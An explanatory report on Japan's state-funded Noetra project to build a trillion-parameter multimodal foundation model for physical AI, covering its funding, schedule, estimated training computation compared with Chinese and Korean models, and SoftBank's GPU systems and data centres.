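# Compute, data and money behind Japan's plan for a trillion-parameter AI model

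## The plan and how it has changed since April 2026

Noetra is a Japanese company that is building a large AI model mainly for robots, vehicles and factory equipment. Sony, Honda, the electronics and IT company NEC and the telecommunications company SoftBank led its founding in spring 2026, and by July it had 44 investors. SoftBank is a subsidiary of SoftBank Group, the investor in OpenAI, but the two companies' money is separate. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) finances the work through a five-year programme called FRONTia, with 387.3 billion yen in the first year and about one trillion yen planned in all. Press reports in April 2026 said the model would have about one trillion parameters and was due by the end of the decade. When Noetra launched its research in July, it published a schedule of what its models should be able to do but did not specify their size.

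### The basic terms

An AI model of this kind is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In training, the model processes data in small units called tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of images, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the model's output is off. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The calculations run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do a great many of these operations at once. Developers also call the finished parameters weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough GPUs can run the model.

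A foundation model is a general model that developers train once, on broad data, so that others can adapt it. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), a set of slides on how the ministry will judge the programme, describes a stack of five layers. From the bottom up, they are computing infrastructure, the foundation model, models for a single industry, models for a single company, and the applications that people use. Noetra's job is to build the foundation model. It is to be multimodal, meaning that it handles images, video, sound and eventually sensor readings as well as text.

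Physical AI is AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it by controlling machines. METI's examples are robots that steer themselves, factories that regulate their own processes, and self-driving cars and trucks.

The Japanese fiscal year runs from April to March, which affects how to read every date in the plan. Fiscal 2026 ends on 31 March 2027, so a model promised "in fiscal 2026" would still be on time if it arrived in March 2027.

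### From a budget plan to a company

*Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (Jiji Press, 21 December 2025) reported that the government planned to spend around one trillion yen on domestic AI development over five years, and that a company not yet founded would probably apply for the money. More than ten Japanese companies, including SoftBank, would invest in the new company in the spring. Its engineers would come from SoftBank, the Tokyo AI developer Preferred Networks and elsewhere. At this point the plan was to build the largest foundation model in Japan, starting in fiscal 2026, according to *Japan’s $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (Çelebi, 2025).

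The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), the national agency that runs the programme for METI, opened its call for proposals on 24 March 2026 and closed it at noon on 22 April. Its guidelines for applicants, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), required each proposal to cover the whole project, from the basic language and reasoning model to the version for the physical world, with a development part and a research part for each. NEDO also told reviewers to look for people who had built foundation models from scratch and run large numbers of GPUs. Few groups in Japan could have met those conditions, and the company that Jiji Press had described in December fitted them closely. Applicants too new to have three years of accounts could submit whatever they had since their founding.

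On 12 April, ten days before the deadline, Jiji Press reported in *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026) that the four firms had formed the company. Each had taken a stake of more than 10%, and several other firms were negotiating for smaller ones. A day later SiliconANGLE (2026) translated the company's name as "Japan AI Foundation Model Development" and reported that it planned to hire about 100 AI engineers and that a senior SoftBank executive would be its president. By then the investors also included Japan's three largest banks and two steelmakers, Nippon Steel and Kobe Steel.

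NEDO made its decision on 30 June, as scheduled. Its list of winners, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, has a single entry with two partners: Noetra, with its former name in brackets, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute. In NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, Noetra develops the models and supplies them to users, while AIST works with research institutions in Japan and abroad on theory, component technologies and model architecture, so that the project does not depend on one company's ideas. A day after the decision, CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported that the model is part of a larger government plan, which foresees 10 million AI-equipped robots at work in more than a dozen sectors by 2040.

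Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, spent years building language models at SoftBank. In a July interview with Reuters, he called the venture a last chance for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). He argues for a domestic model partly to keep secrets from leaking abroad and partly to avoid interruptions. Asia Times quotes him warning that a factory's production line could stop if a foreign model controlled it and a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the model's use.

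On 16 July Noetra and its four core companies announced that full-scale research had begun. Noetra now had 44 investors, with most of the newcomers from manufacturing. Press accounts differ on whether the 44 include the core companies. The companies' own announcement gives 44 as the total, as does *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) by the market research firm IDC, but Stan adds the 44 to the four core companies. The announcement also gave the first dates for hardware. Noetra will begin on computers at Japan-based providers, and plans its own machine with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, which should start operating in June 2028.

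NEDO's timetable scheduled the contract signing for late August, with a first contract period ending in March 2028. No change to the dates, the partners or the first model became widely known between September and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the plan is on track, because the first date on which Noetra could visibly miss a target is 31 March 2027.

### Three stages to March 2031

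Noetra's schedule closely follows the state's. NEDO's basic plan for the programme, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* (March 2026), sets an interim goal for March 2029 and a final goal for March 2031. Noetra schedules its second and third stages for the fiscal years that end in those months.

| Noetra's stage | When | What the model should do | The state's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | In phases from fiscal 2026 | Understand Japanese well, reason logically and follow instructions; serve as the core of AI agents | At least one model released in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2030 |
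| "Omni-modal" model | By fiscal 2028 | Process text, images, video and audio together | By March 2029, recognition and reasoning across these kinds of data, and the ability to generate training data for other models |
| "Real-world Native AI" | Fiscal 2030 | Understand space and physical properties; work in real environments | By March 2031, reasoning that combines all of the above with information about physical space |

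The first stage is the least ambitious. METI wants a model with the same basic performance as the open models, whose weights anyone can download, that Japanese companies already use. A company that picks Noetra's first model would gain little in ability, but it would have a supplier in Japan and a base that should improve every year. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, reported on 30 June that Noetra and AIST would release a first model "as early as this fiscal year" and an improved version every fiscal year after that, using data from manufacturers and other companies. METI's target is stricter, with the first release due in fiscal 2026. In its announcement, Noetra promised only to start building the reasoning model in phases from that year.

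The second stage is set for fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029, ten months after the planned start of Noetra's own computer. Any delay in construction would shorten that period, and all computing before June 2028 has to run on other companies' machines.

NEDO's goal for March 2029 is a model that can produce synthetic data, meaning artificial examples on which companies can train smaller and more efficient models of their own. This is why a robot project would want a very large model. The small models would run in a robot arm or a car, while the large one would stay in a data centre and produce their training data. For the final stage, NEDO's summary of the proposal describes a "world foundation model" that recognises physical space, with the eventual aim of AI that can reproduce and predict what happens in it. Noetra is to release the weights of its models within Japan while the programme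 is running.

Physical AI has been the plan's final aim from the beginning, but expectations of how the general model underneath it should compare with foreign ones have fallen since the spring. In April Jiji Press wrote that the new company aimed to overtake the American and Chinese leaders. By July Asia Times was reporting that Noetra did not intend to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general-purpose models, and that METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, saw Japan's chance in data from places such as factories, elderly care and disaster response.

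### Where the trillion comes from

The trillion-parameter target first appeared in the news in April 2026. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* reported a goal of roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade, citing the business daily Nikkei. Digitimes, which compared the target with the largest existing Japanese models at around 700 billion parameters, also drew on Nikkei's English edition, so the two reports are probably one piece of evidence. Jiji Press, which had its own sources for the founding, gave no figure.

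SoftBank was planning a language model of around a trillion parameters before Noetra existed. The English edition of its 2025 integrated report came out on 31 October 2025, according to SoftBank's *Sovereign AI as a Growth Driver* (2025). In *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, which is part of that report, the executive in charge described a cycle meant to speed up the model's development. A large "teacher" model generates training data for smaller ones, a method known as distillation, and a "team of specialists" then helps SoftBank build a stronger teacher.

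Preferred Networks, the other main source of Noetra's engineers, has also worked at the trillion-parameter scale. Its subsidiary Preferred Elements ran a state-backed project in fiscal 2023 and 2024, which NEDO summarises in *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*. The company set out to build a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters and to test pretraining, the long first phase of training, on a language model with one trillion. It planned to produce the weights of the smaller model and know-how from the larger one, so the trillion-parameter training was an experiment that did not leave a model for others to use.

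Noetra most likely inherited the trillion-parameter figure from its founders' earlier plans. The state did not ask for it. NEDO's basic plan, its call for proposals, METI's slides of 13 April and the joint announcement of 16 July contain no parameter count. Nvidia mentions trillion-parameter-scale training in connection with Noetra's planned computer, but this describes what the hardware can do and does not commit Noetra to training a model of that size. The winning proposal may well include a parameter count, because NEDO instructed reviewers to check applicants' plans for computing and datasets, but NEDO's public summary of the proposal does not give one.

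The state will measure the model's performance, so Noetra could succeed with 400 billion parameters if the model scored well enough, and even two trillion would not guarantee success. NEDO expects to use established benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning. It concedes that no settled benchmarks exist yet for multimodal models, so it will revise the targets every year. Outside experts will decide at an annual review, called the stage gate, whether the project continues. METI left the required performance level for fiscal 2026 to the selection committee and the level for fiscal 2028 to later reviews.

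The trillion-parameter figure is still the only public indication of the scale Noetra's founders have in mind, and it is large by Japanese standards. In September 2026 the National Institute of Informatics released its newest open models for Japanese, LLM-jp-4.1. The largest has about 33 billion parameters, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応*. One trillion would be about thirty times that, but less than one and a half times the 700 billion that Digitimes gives for the largest Japanese models. Neither ratio translates directly into cost, because many current models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The April reports did not specify how many the planned model would use.

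## How much computation a trillion-parameter model needs

Two models with a trillion parameters each can differ about fortyfold in the computation that their training takes, because it depends on two other numbers: how many parameters the model uses for each token, known as its active parameters, and how many tokens it processes during training. Engineers estimate it with a short rule:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

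A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture of experts uses only a small fraction of them. This accounts for most of the fortyfold difference.

### Where the 6 comes from

The rule dates from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and follows from the computation done on each token in training. Most parameters are weights, numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs before adding up the results. In the forward pass, when the model calculates its output, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter.

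In the backward pass, the training program works out how the error would change if it altered each number slightly. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains that this takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the program has to do the calculation once for the weights, to adjust them, and once for each layer's inputs, to trace the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds about 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of about 6.

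The rule leaves out attention, the operation in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also left it out because it usually made up less than 10% of the total computation. This holds for short texts, but the computation attention needs per token grows with the length of the input, so it matters more for a model meant to process video.

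### A dense model with a trillion parameters

The developer chooses the number of tokens. The best-known guide to that choice comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a fixed amount of computation is better spent on a larger model or on more data. To find out, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted curves to the results in three different ways. One of the three uses this formula:

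loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Since the available compute limits 6 × N × D, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and the best choice balances the second and third terms. All three methods suggested increasing parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion. Earlier work had recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

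Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training Gopher, an existing model four times as large, on far less data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

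At that ratio, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model of this size, about 220 times the computation used to train Gopher. Their figures are slightly higher because the ratio used here is rounded down to 20. Doubling the size of a dense model roughly quadruples its training computation, because the number of tokens doubles too.

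This projection is a long extrapolation, since a trillion parameters is more than sixty times the size of the largest model behind the fitted curves. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the curve bends at high compute budgets, so they may have overestimated the best model size. Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they train small models on far more tokens than that, accepting less efficient training to get a model that is cheap to run. The figure of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is best read as the computation a trillion-parameter model would need if its developer used none of the savings that have become standard since 2022.

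### A mixture of experts of the same size

Splitting up the model saves the most computation. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores, so the other experts perform no computation on it.

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this type from Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Each expert layer has 384 experts, from which the router picks 8 for each token, and one more expert that processes every token.

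By the rule, pretraining took 6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one fortieth of the dense case. Most of the reduction comes from having about 31 times fewer active parameters, and the rest comes from training on somewhat fewer tokens.

The inactive parameters still improve the model. Moonshot trained a series of small models that always used 8 experts per token and varied the total number of experts. More experts meant a lower loss for the same computation. A model with 384 experts needed 41% less computation to reach a given loss than one with 64. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues cited a less favourable study, in which the advantage of such designs shrank as models grew, but they suspected that it had underestimated the advantage by training every model on the same number of tokens. Moonshot's tests support their suspicion, but the tests were thousands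 of times smaller than the final training run.

The drawbacks of the mixture-of-experts design are the memory and engineering effort it requires. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all trillion parameters have to be held in memory. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte, which is more than a single GPU holds, so the developer has to spread the model over many chips and move tokens between them. A dense trillion-parameter model trained with forty times the computation would presumably be better than Kimi K2, but it would also need about thirty times as much computation for every token it processed afterwards.

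The same calculation works for other recent models whose developers have published the number of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives this number for two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Two Korean projects are closer to Noetra's situation. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the telecommunications company SKT trained from scratch, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents its model as a "Korean sovereign AI".

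| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Computation by the rule (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter (hypothetical) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 | 15 | 10 | 0.9 |

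DeepSeek-V4-Flash has just over a quarter of Kimi K2's parameters but took over 80% as much computation to train, because DeepSeek used twice as many tokens. A.X K2 has slightly more active parameters than Kimi K2 but took just over half as much computation to train.

If Noetra builds a trillion-parameter model with 30 to 50 billion active parameters and trains it on 10 to 33 trillion tokens, one pretraining run will take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of days this takes depends on how many GPUs Noetra uses, how fast they are and how well the engineers keep them busy.

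### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only a single successful pretraining run. A project also needs computation for the other work surrounding that run. Developers publish much less about this, but their reports contain enough numbers to estimate some orders of magnitude.

A developer can train the full-size model only once or twice, so it has to settle the design beforehand with small experiments. In the *Kimi K2* report, the test models that Moonshot used to choose the number of attention heads took between 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. A hundred of the largest would add only 3% to the computation for the main run. Moonshot also trained a medium-sized model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and training a model of that size adds nearly 2% for every trillion tokens. A new team will probably need more tests than an experienced one, although it can copy many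 settings from published reports.

The medium-sized test also shows how a full run can fail. Moonshot wanted to use a training method called Muon, which lets a model learn more from each token than the usual method does. In the test, some of the numbers inside the attention layers grew past 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. Moonshot added a step that scales the weights back whenever this happens, and the full run then went through all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. If Moonshot had found the problem halfway through the full run and restarted from the beginning, it would have lost 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers save copies of the model during training so that they rarely have to restart from the beginning.

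After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Each token in this stage takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it. Developers often repeat the stage several times. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then taught a single model to imitate them. Moonshot trained nine such specialised versions for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model can act, for training and evaluation combined. If K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, generated 20,000 tokens in each sandbox and learned from all of them,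 this would take about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute used for Kimi K2's entire pretraining.

SKT's figures suggest a much smaller share for A.X K2, where all training after pretraining used about 0.3 trillion of the 8.5 trillion tokens, or less than 4%. The share of computation is probably higher, because a model generates many attempts that never become training tokens.

Generating synthetic data also takes computation, at 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter of the model that writes it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, mentions about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Generating that many with a model like Kimi K2 would take 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used to pretrain Kimi K2. A dense trillion-parameter model would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times Kimi K2's pretraining. This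 difference matters particularly to Noetra because the programme's goal for March 2029 is a model that produces training data for others.

Video enters the rule as tokens, so the computation it requires depends on how many frames the developer uses and how many tokens represent each frame. At 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, an hour of video is about 920,000 tokens. Turing, a Japanese developer of self-driving technology, planned to use about 10,000 hours of driving video in an earlier state-backed project. That would be about 9 billion tokens, a negligible amount for a model of Kimi K2's size. A million hours would add about 6% to Kimi K2's pretraining, or 60% at ten frames per second. Robots that have to react to fast movement may well need the higher rate.

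For long videos, attention also adds a lot of computation that the rule leaves out. *CWM* gives this as 6 × input length × width of the model × number of layers, in FLOP per token. For a model with Kimi K2's width and number of layers, and with ordinary attention, this adds about 5% to the rule's figure when the input is 4,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens, attention takes 1.7 times the rule's figure, and for the hour of video above, about twelve times. Developers therefore replace ordinary attention with forms that need less computation. With a million tokens of input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token that the company's previous model did. Solar Open 2 uses a simplified form of attention in three out of four layers and needs about a quarter of the computation and memory.

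Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model trained on images and text together, is the closest precedent for Noetra's second stage, the model for text, images, video and audio. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot mixed visual tokens into pretraining from early on, whereas the conventional method is to add them to a finished text model. An updated version of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the training at about 15 trillion mixed tokens, though the survey is a weaker source than Moonshot's own reports. If its figure is right, training on those tokens took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as the text training of Kimi K2.

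Finally, using the model takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes per token. The total computation for use therefore overtakes pretraining once the model has handled three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Kimi K2, that is 46.5 trillion tokens. A million office workers who each used 50,000 tokens a day would reach that total in about two and a half years. AI agents that work for hours at a time could reach it much sooner.

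The state wants Noetra to produce at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030, and five separate pretraining runs would take up to five times as much computation as one. Noetra can avoid most of this extra computation by improving the same model for several years. Moonshot kept Kimi K2's size, a trillion parameters with 32 billion active, for both K2.5 and its successor K2.6, as *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4 falls just behind* reports.

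### The trillion-parameter models of late 2026

A trillion parameters was already a common size for Chinese open-weight models when Noetra was founded, and the largest are now much bigger. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date and reported that Alibaba would soon release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed Qwen3.8, an updated Kimi K3.1 Pro and a trillion-parameter model from the electronics company Xiaomi.

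| Model | Developer | Total parameters (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Computation per trillion training tokens (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1 | 32 | 1.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 | 42 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 | 49 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2.4 | 95 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 | 104 | 6.2 |

All five are mixtures of experts, and none uses more than about 4% of its parameters for a single token. LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Another Chinese company, MiniMax, plans a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, according to the same article.

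DeepSeek has published the number of tokens it used to train V4-Pro, the model's design and the steps that followed pretraining. For Kimi K2, Moonshot named the type of GPU, Nvidia's H800, and described how it prepared the data. Moonshot has also released the weights and a technical report for its new model, K3, as it promised in *Kimi K3* (2026). K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as much as Kimi K2 but a sixth of the dense case.

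Developers disagree about how much size still matters. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open models have improved mainly through better training after pretraining, while most have stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expects this approach to produce increasingly similar models that fall further behind the best closed ones, so it wants larger models trained on more data. K3's results partly support this view. When Moonshot released the weights, K3 ranked third in Artificial Analysis' tests, behind two closed models, and in November K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring large open model.

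The rest of the November list fits Moonshot's view less well. Tencent's Hy4 scored 327 and an updated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 324, placing them just behind K3.1 Pro at 341, though both have fewer than 800 billion parameters. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with a trillion parameters, scored 321. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 180 billion, scored 320, two points more than the company's 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Differences of a few points mean little, but if size were decisive, a model 13 times as large should score clearly higher.

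DeepSeek made a more controlled comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), testing its base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, under identical conditions. The new model has 552 billion parameters, of which at most 16 billion are active. It performed about as well as V4-Pro, which has about three times as many total and active parameters. DeepSeek credits part of the gain to better preparation of the training data. The company ran the evaluation itself and chose the tests. Solar Open 2, a model from outside China, essentially matched V4-Pro on a benchmark of Korean office work with less than a sixth of the parameters.

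Training also keeps getting more efficient. Kimi K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, according to the newsletter. SKT trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its predecessor, yet the new model scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2029 should therefore produce a considerably better model than Kimi K2, if Noetra's engineers keep up with published methods. The same progress will also improve the free models that Japanese companies compare with Noetra's.

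### Earlier large models in Japan

Japanese developers have planned training runs of roughly this scale before, though with a different design. The state supported many of them through GENIAC, a generative AI programme. NEDO's list of projects includes two such plans. The National Institute of Informatics planned a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, about half of them Japanese. Stockmark, a Tokyo company that sells AI for business documents, planned a model with 100 billion parameters and about 2 trillion tokens. If both models were dense, the rule gives 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first and 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the second, each nearly half the computation of Kimi K2.

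Preferred Elements had the most ambitious plan, which was to build a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters and to try pretraining one with a trillion. The 100-billion-parameter model became PLaMo-100B. In the group's next project on the list, Preferred Elements and its parent, Preferred Networks, planned to use language models to generate a very large, high-quality dataset, then train a mixture-of-experts model on it with at most 30 billion parameters in total. The goal was to beat PLaMo-100B on three Japanese benchmarks. If the engineers who move from Preferred Networks to Noetra bring experience from this project, it may be more useful than the trillion-parameter trial, since better data has been one of the main ways to reduce computation.

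Other developers have also moved to smaller models or to foreign ones. The largest of the National Institute of Informatics' newest models has 33 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the size it had planned under GENIAC. In July 2026 Stockmark released a model for reading Japanese documents, built on one of Nvidia's open models (NVIDIA, 2026). The Institute of Science Tokyo similarly builds its Swallow models by training existing models further to improve their Japanese.

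SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has kept developing its own series, Sarashina. The company said in *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025) that it would use SoftBank's new GPU system for this work. By July 2026, according to NVIDIA, Japan's Digital Agency had selected Sarashina3 mini for specialised uses. Neither announcement gives the size of the models. A government customer is a more tangible result than most of the GENIAC projects have produced, but the selected model is, judging by its name, the small one in the series.

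To repeat Kimi K2's pretraining, Noetra would need about twice as much computation and more than eleven times as many tokens as the National Institute of Informatics planned to use for its 175-billion-parameter model.

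## SoftBank's data centres and GPUs in Japan

SoftBank has installed four GPU systems in Japan since 2023, with more than 11,000 GPUs in all. Its largest working system could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in about ten days. SoftBank is also building two large data centres, at Tomakomai in Hokkaido and Sakai in Osaka Prefecture, but neither had opened by the summer of 2026. Noetra has to train on machines at Japan-based providers until its own computer starts in June 2028. SoftBank is an obvious candidate because it has GPUs and owns part of Noetra, but it intends to use its GPUs mainly for its own services.

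### Four GPU systems

SoftBank gives the speed of its systems in exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ FLOP per second). The first system, with about 2,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Ampere generation, started in September 2023 and reached 0.7 exaFLOPS. According to SoftBank (2024), about 4,000 GPUs of the next generation, Hopper, brought the total to 4.7 exaFLOPS in October 2024. At that time, the company planned to have about 10,000 GPUs by March 2026 and to reach 25.7 exaFLOPS at a later date.

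SoftBank passed 10,000 GPUs eight months early. On 22 July 2025 it deployed more than 4,000 Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs, and SoftBank (2025) put the new total at 13.7 exaFLOPS. The B200 system, CHIE-4, accounts for 9.0 exaFLOPS of that total. In November 2025 CHIE-4 ranked first in Japan and fifth in the world on HPL-MxP (SoftBank, 2025), a benchmark that allows a computer to do most of its arithmetic with low-precision numbers, as AI training does.

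SoftBank's newest system uses GB200 machines, in which 72 Blackwell GPUs share a liquid-cooled rack. It started on 22 December 2025 with 1,224 GPUs in 17 racks, and SoftBank designed it to grow to more than 4,000 GPUs (SoftBank, 2025). The full system would reach 10.6 exaFLOPS, while the part that started in December should reach about 3.1. The announcement by SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model subsidiary, mentions the 10.6 figure close to the 1,224 GPUs, so readers could mistake it for the capacity of the first part. SoftBank gave no date for the expansion, which would raise its total across all systems to 24.3 exaFLOPS, just short of the target from 2024.

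The December announcement does not specify the number format behind the 10.6 exaFLOPS figure, which affects every estimate of training time. A Blackwell GPU calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The stated speeds work out to about 2.5 petaFLOPS (thousandths of an exaFLOPS) per GPU for the full GB200 system and about 2.2 for CHIE-4, both close to Nvidia's ratings for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. SoftBank is certainly not using 64-bit numbers, because TOP500, a supercomputer ranking that does, lists a theoretical peak of only 152 petaFLOPS for CHIE-4, a sixtieth of SoftBank's figure.

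The table assumes 16-bit speeds and a utilisation of 40%, meaning the GPUs achieve 40% of their theoretical speed during training. It covers the two cases from the previous section: a mixture of experts like Kimi K2 and a dense model with a trillion parameters.

| System | Speed (exaFLOPS) | Mixture of experts (days) | Dense model (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 system, first 1,224 GPUs | 3.1 | 28 | 1,130 |
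| Hopper system | 4.0 | 22 | 870 |
| CHIE-4 | 9.0 | 10 | 390 |
| GB200 system, fully expanded | 10.6 | 8 | 330 |

If the 10.6 exaFLOPS were an 8-bit figure, a 16-bit run on the full GB200 system would take 16 days for the mixture of experts and about 660 days for the dense model. Utilisation is the larger uncertainty. In a mixture of experts, GPUs often wait while tokens travel to experts on other chips, and a new team may well achieve only 20% utilisation, which would double every figure in the table. The GB200 racks reduce this waiting because fast direct links connect all 72 GPUs in a rack.

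CHIE-4 should have enough memory to train a trillion-parameter model. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the running statistics used to adjust them, or 16 terabytes in total. About 90 of CHIE-4's GPUs, with 180 gigabytes each, could hold that. Intermediate results need more space, but CHIE-4 has over 4,000 GPUs.

The combined speed of all four systems overstates how fast Noetra could train a single model. GPUs training one model together have to exchange results after every step, so the Blackwell chips would be idle much of the time while the Ampere chips finished. The older systems are better suited to small experiments, preparing data and running finished models.

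The state has supported this build-up. METI certified SoftBank's GPU platform under the Economic Security Promotion Act, which allows the government to subsidise the supply of goods and services it considers critical, including cloud computing. SoftBank mentions the certification in each of its announcements of the Hopper, B200 and GB200 systems, but doesn't give a subsidy amount. It also says in each that it will offer computing to a wide range of AI developers in Japan, a group that now includes Noetra.

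### Tomakomai

SoftBank and its subsidiary IDC Frontier broke ground on a data centre at Tomakomai on 15 April 2025. SoftBank's *Laying the Foundation for the AI Era* describes a site of 700,000 square metres that should eventually have more than 300 megawatts (MW) of power, all of it from renewable sources in Hokkaido. The cold climate reduces the energy needed for cooling.

The first building is much smaller, at about 50 MW, and is due to open by 31 March 2027, according to SoftBank's *Delivering Next-generation Social Infrastructure to Support a Society that Coexists with AI*, a page of company targets. Nvidia (2026) plans 140 MW for the 27,500 GPUs of Noetra's own computer. At the same power per GPU, 50 MW would be enough for about 9,800 GPUs, nearly as many as SoftBank had in all of Japan in mid-2025.

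In February 2026 the manager responsible for construction estimated that the Tomakomai data centre was 60 to 70% complete. The estimate, given in SoftBank's *Building for the AI Era*, makes the project sound further along than it was because it includes design studies, the choice of contractors and consultations with the authorities since about 2023. The manager also said that a data centre of this size usually takes about five years from concept to completion. At that pace, Tomakomai would open in 2028.

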